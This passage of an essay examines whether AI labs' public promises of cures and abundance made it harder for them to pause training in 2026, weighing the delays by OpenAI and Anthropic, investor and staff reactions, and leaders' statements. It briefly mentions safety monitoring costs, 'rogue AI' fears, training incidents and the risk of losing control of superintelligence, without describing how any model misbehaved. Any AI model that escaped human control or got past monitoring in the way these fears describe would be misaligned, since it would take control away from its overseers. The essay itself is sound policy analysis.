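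A lab that paused training could also earn money by using the freed computers to serve waiting customers, if the computers were suited to that work. In September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

Some safety measures take up more computing power than a short pause would, but attract less attention. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds 20% to its computing needs. If that applied to all of the company's work, monitoring would take up far more computing power in a year than a complete two-week shutdown, which would waste about 4% of the year's capacity. A shutdown might alarm investors who will rarely ask about monitoring.

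Anthropic's compute commitments for the year from October 2026 come to $70.7 billion, or about $8 billion for six weeks. If a quarter of that capacity stood idle throughout the delay, Anthropic would waste about $2 billion, a rough upper limit on the cost of idle compute. It could easily afford this even without the money from its share sale. Losing ground to rivals could cost much more, but neither company has published an estimate that would allow a similar calculation.

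### Models that labs withheld

Labs had held back finished models before. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, a system that generates text, because it feared people would misuse the full version, which it released that November. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so hardly anyone had made plans that depended on GPT-2.

By 2026 the labs had far more to lose. In April Anthropic revealed an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit security flaws people had missed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic kept its most impressive model off the market even though the company was growing very fast and already had large contracts.

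In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) covered OpenAI's delay to Astra. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after moving it to more secure systems, whereas it had held back the full GPT-2 for nine months. We would expect a shorter delay if promises and paying customers made waiting harder. But OpenAI also faced much stronger competition in 2026, and it had more staff and better tools for testing a model quickly.

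### How customers and investors reacted

Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that talk of pacing alarmed some startups that buy from the labs. A startup may design a product that will work well only with the next model, much as people in Kydland and Prescott's example build houses on a flood plain because they expect a dam. Such a startup has a reason to object to a delay even if it has never heard a lab leader talk about cures.

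On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that labs could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

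The suit concerns an alleged agreement between companies, so it does little to deter a lab from pausing alone. It could discourage a joint pause, which would otherwise be easier for labs because no rival would gain from it. Competition law protects customers whether or not anyone has promised them abundance, so this obstacle isn't part of A, the penalty for disappointing people who relied on a promise.

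Investors seem to have taken Anthropic's delay calmly. In November they paid more than the planned price for its shares, which then opened 34% above what they had paid, according to EconoTimes. On the same day, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic would not let business or political pressure set its pace, so investors who disliked that prospect could have chosen not to buy.

However, the share price is a poor measure of the delay's cost. In the earlier valuation example, receiving all future cash six weeks late reduced a company's value by about 1%. For Anthropic that would be about $16 billion, but the true effect should be smaller because the company kept selling its existing models. The shares fell by roughly an eighth between the opening and the close on their first day, so a 1% change would have been very hard to detect. A much larger loss of confidence would probably have reduced demand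 for the shares. Investors apparently did not take a delay of more than a month as a sign that growth was ending.

### How staff and rivals reacted

In July more than 1,100 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI development. The number of signatures later passed 1,200. According to Axios, the signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

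Critics called the signatories naive about China and accused them of seeking rules that would favour their own companies. They also pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could in theory stop on its own, an objection The AI Daily Brief said had merit. The pauses that summer partly support this objection, because the labs could evidently cope with stopping some training for a few weeks. Nobody has tested whether a lab could cope with stopping for a year.

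Some staff wanted their employers to go further. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

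The New Republic had predicted that employees would leave for rivals if a lab stopped, but Coxon left because the labs were still racing. One resignation can't show which kind of departure is more common, and people who leave out of impatience with a pause have less reason to announce it. But the petition and the November report suggest that staff also penalize a lab for going ahead. In the decision rule, this is B, the penalty for breaking a promise of caution.

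Rivals were slower to act together. Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff in September, according to Siddiqui. In October he explained to them three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would struggle to get every leading lab to agree. At the end of November he was still asking labs to accept shared limits.

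### What Amodei said about stopping

In a November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He meant a general halt, since he announced the delay to Anthropic's own training in the same essay.

AI's benefits were one of his reasons, along with the threat from authoritarian states and his belief that companies can build AI safely. But he would presumably value cures just as much if he had never promised them. His reluctance would be an effect of the promise only if it came partly from investors, customers or officials who relied on it, and he doesn't mention any obligation to them.

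In his September essay, he had explained why he wanted to slow down. He feared that if models became more capable without becoming better aligned, an incident within 6 to 12 months could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The earlier example used a similar figure for L, the harm a lab might avert.

Amodei committed Anthropic to only the first of three steps, letting in outside evaluators. The second step depends on cooperation between labs in democratic countries, and the third on cooperation between governments, including China's. He argued that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a lab acting alone would lose some of that advantage.

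Amodei also argues that a lab with good safety practices attracts better staff, and that its competitors then copy those practices to keep up. He says this works better when the careful lab is ahead, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". By this reasoning, a long pause could reduce both Anthropic's revenue and its influence on other labs' safety. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to grow, and it would apply equally to a lab that had never promised AI abundance.

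The optimism that Mowshowitz criticised matters a great deal here because, if companies can't build advanced AI safely, the benefits may never arrive and beating authoritarian states to it would be of little value. Amodei accepts this and says Anthropic would then stop. In the meantime, he again wants the government to be able to block models, during training or before release, if their safety has not kept up with their abilities.

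### What OpenAI said about stopping

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for slower progress on 6 September, three days after the company released Astra. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, he said OpenAI was prepared to hold off on further scaling when necessary, but he did not announce an immediate slowdown.

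Pachocki also wrote that the strongest argument he could see for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences against other AI, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He warned against using this argument as an excuse for recklessness. If promises of cures and wealth were the main thing keeping OpenAI from pausing, we might expect its chief scientist to have put them first. But he was writing for readers worried about safety, and may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade them.

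Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, addressed abundance more directly on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible. They called this goal "both the reason to keep building AI" and the reason to limit how far it surpasses people. They said it was imperative to build smarter AI, citing treatments for disease among its benefits, but that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

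A promise worded like this allows for a pause. Because OpenAI has promised that people will stay in control, it can present a pause as keeping its word. If it had promised only cures and cheap goods, any delay would count against it. Altman had made a similar allowance in April, when he wrote that OpenAI might at times have to trade away some empowerment. In August he announced the company's pause and, in the same post, said it remained committed to making its most advanced AI widely available. In *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, a forum discussion of that post, a sceptical reader remarked that OpenAI was pausing only some of its training, and only for two weeks.

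Investors might not accept this wording as easily as voters do, because human control doesn't help a lab repay its loans. The November essay also commits OpenAI to very little so far. Altman and Brockman want labs to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of limits. They suggest setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a perplexity of 10 is about equivalent to choosing the next word from ten equally likely ones. Constantin points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

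Semafor's explanation is commercial and doesn't depend on idealism or fear of breaking a promise: "Safety is the product". OpenAI can't last long if its products are unreliable, so stopping to fix them is good business. This explanation fits the two OpenAI pauses that followed incidents better than it fits Anthropic's delay in November, which Amodei described as precautionary. But a company that is about to sell shares, or has just sold them, also has a commercial reason to avoid a serious accident.

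### Testing the promises against the slowdowns

If promises of abundance made it harder to pause, labs would probably pause only briefly, keep their products on sale, and prefer to pause when rivals did too.

The slowdowns were short, but that is weak evidence that promises made stopping harder, because a lab that was worried about competitors or had finished its repairs would also stop only briefly. Suppose someone is 50% confident that promises make stopping harder, and thinks a short pause is 90% likely if they do and 80% likely if they don't. Seeing a short pause should raise their confidence to only about 53%. The promises also hardly required pauses this short, since ten six-week delays would add up to less than 14 months, a small setback for a forecast of cures between 2031 and 2036.

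The labs also protected their products. OpenAI launched Astra while calling for caution, and Rojas notes that Anthropic's delay did not affect any model already on sale. At first this looks like better evidence of commercial pressure, because a lab that cared only about its technical lead should be more willing to delay a product than to interrupt research on the next one. These labs mostly did the reverse.

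A simpler explanation, though, is that the incidents happened during training and testing, so the repairs were needed there, and withdrawing older products would have done little good. Labs also need revenue whether or not their leaders have promised to end disease. The decision to keep selling is therefore evidence that revenue matters to the labs, but only weak evidence about whether the promises do.

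OpenAI and Anthropic carried out all these slowdowns without making them conditional on what anyone else did. Altman had said that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". For larger slowdowns, both companies want other labs or governments to join. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

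This preference for a joint pause suggests that competition deters labs from pausing more than their promises do. Investors might blame a lab less for a joint pause, since no other lab would look better by comparison, but the promised cures would arrive just as late. Having rivals join would therefore help a leader who mainly feared those rivals much more than one who mainly feared breaking a promise of abundance. However, a lab risks little by asking for a joint pause while agreement is unlikely, so accepting one when it was offered would be stronger evidence.

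Anthropic delayed its next model when it was about to hold its record share sale, and it told buyers about the delay. The shares were priced on the expectation of years of rapid growth, so if fear of disappointing investors ever stops a lab from pausing, it should have done so then. The delay is the best evidence against the idea that promises to investors prevent a pause.

The delay was a mild test, because a model that has not begun pre-training can't bring in revenue for some time. Withholding a finished model that customers expected that month would have been much harder. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be open, since share buyers could have sued if it had hidden an important delay. Amodei gave his fuller account 11 days after trading began, though the prospectus had already revealed most of it. OpenAI's decision to postpone its own listing is some evidence in the other direction,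 because Altman linked it to safety.

All of this information comes from two companies, mostly from their own statements. Both want the public to think them responsible and want rules that would bind their competitors, so they have reasons to exaggerate how much they gave up. There is no information about pauses that labs considered and rejected. Anthropic did not announce its summer pause until September, and a lab that saw similar evidence and decided to continue would have had even less reason to say so.
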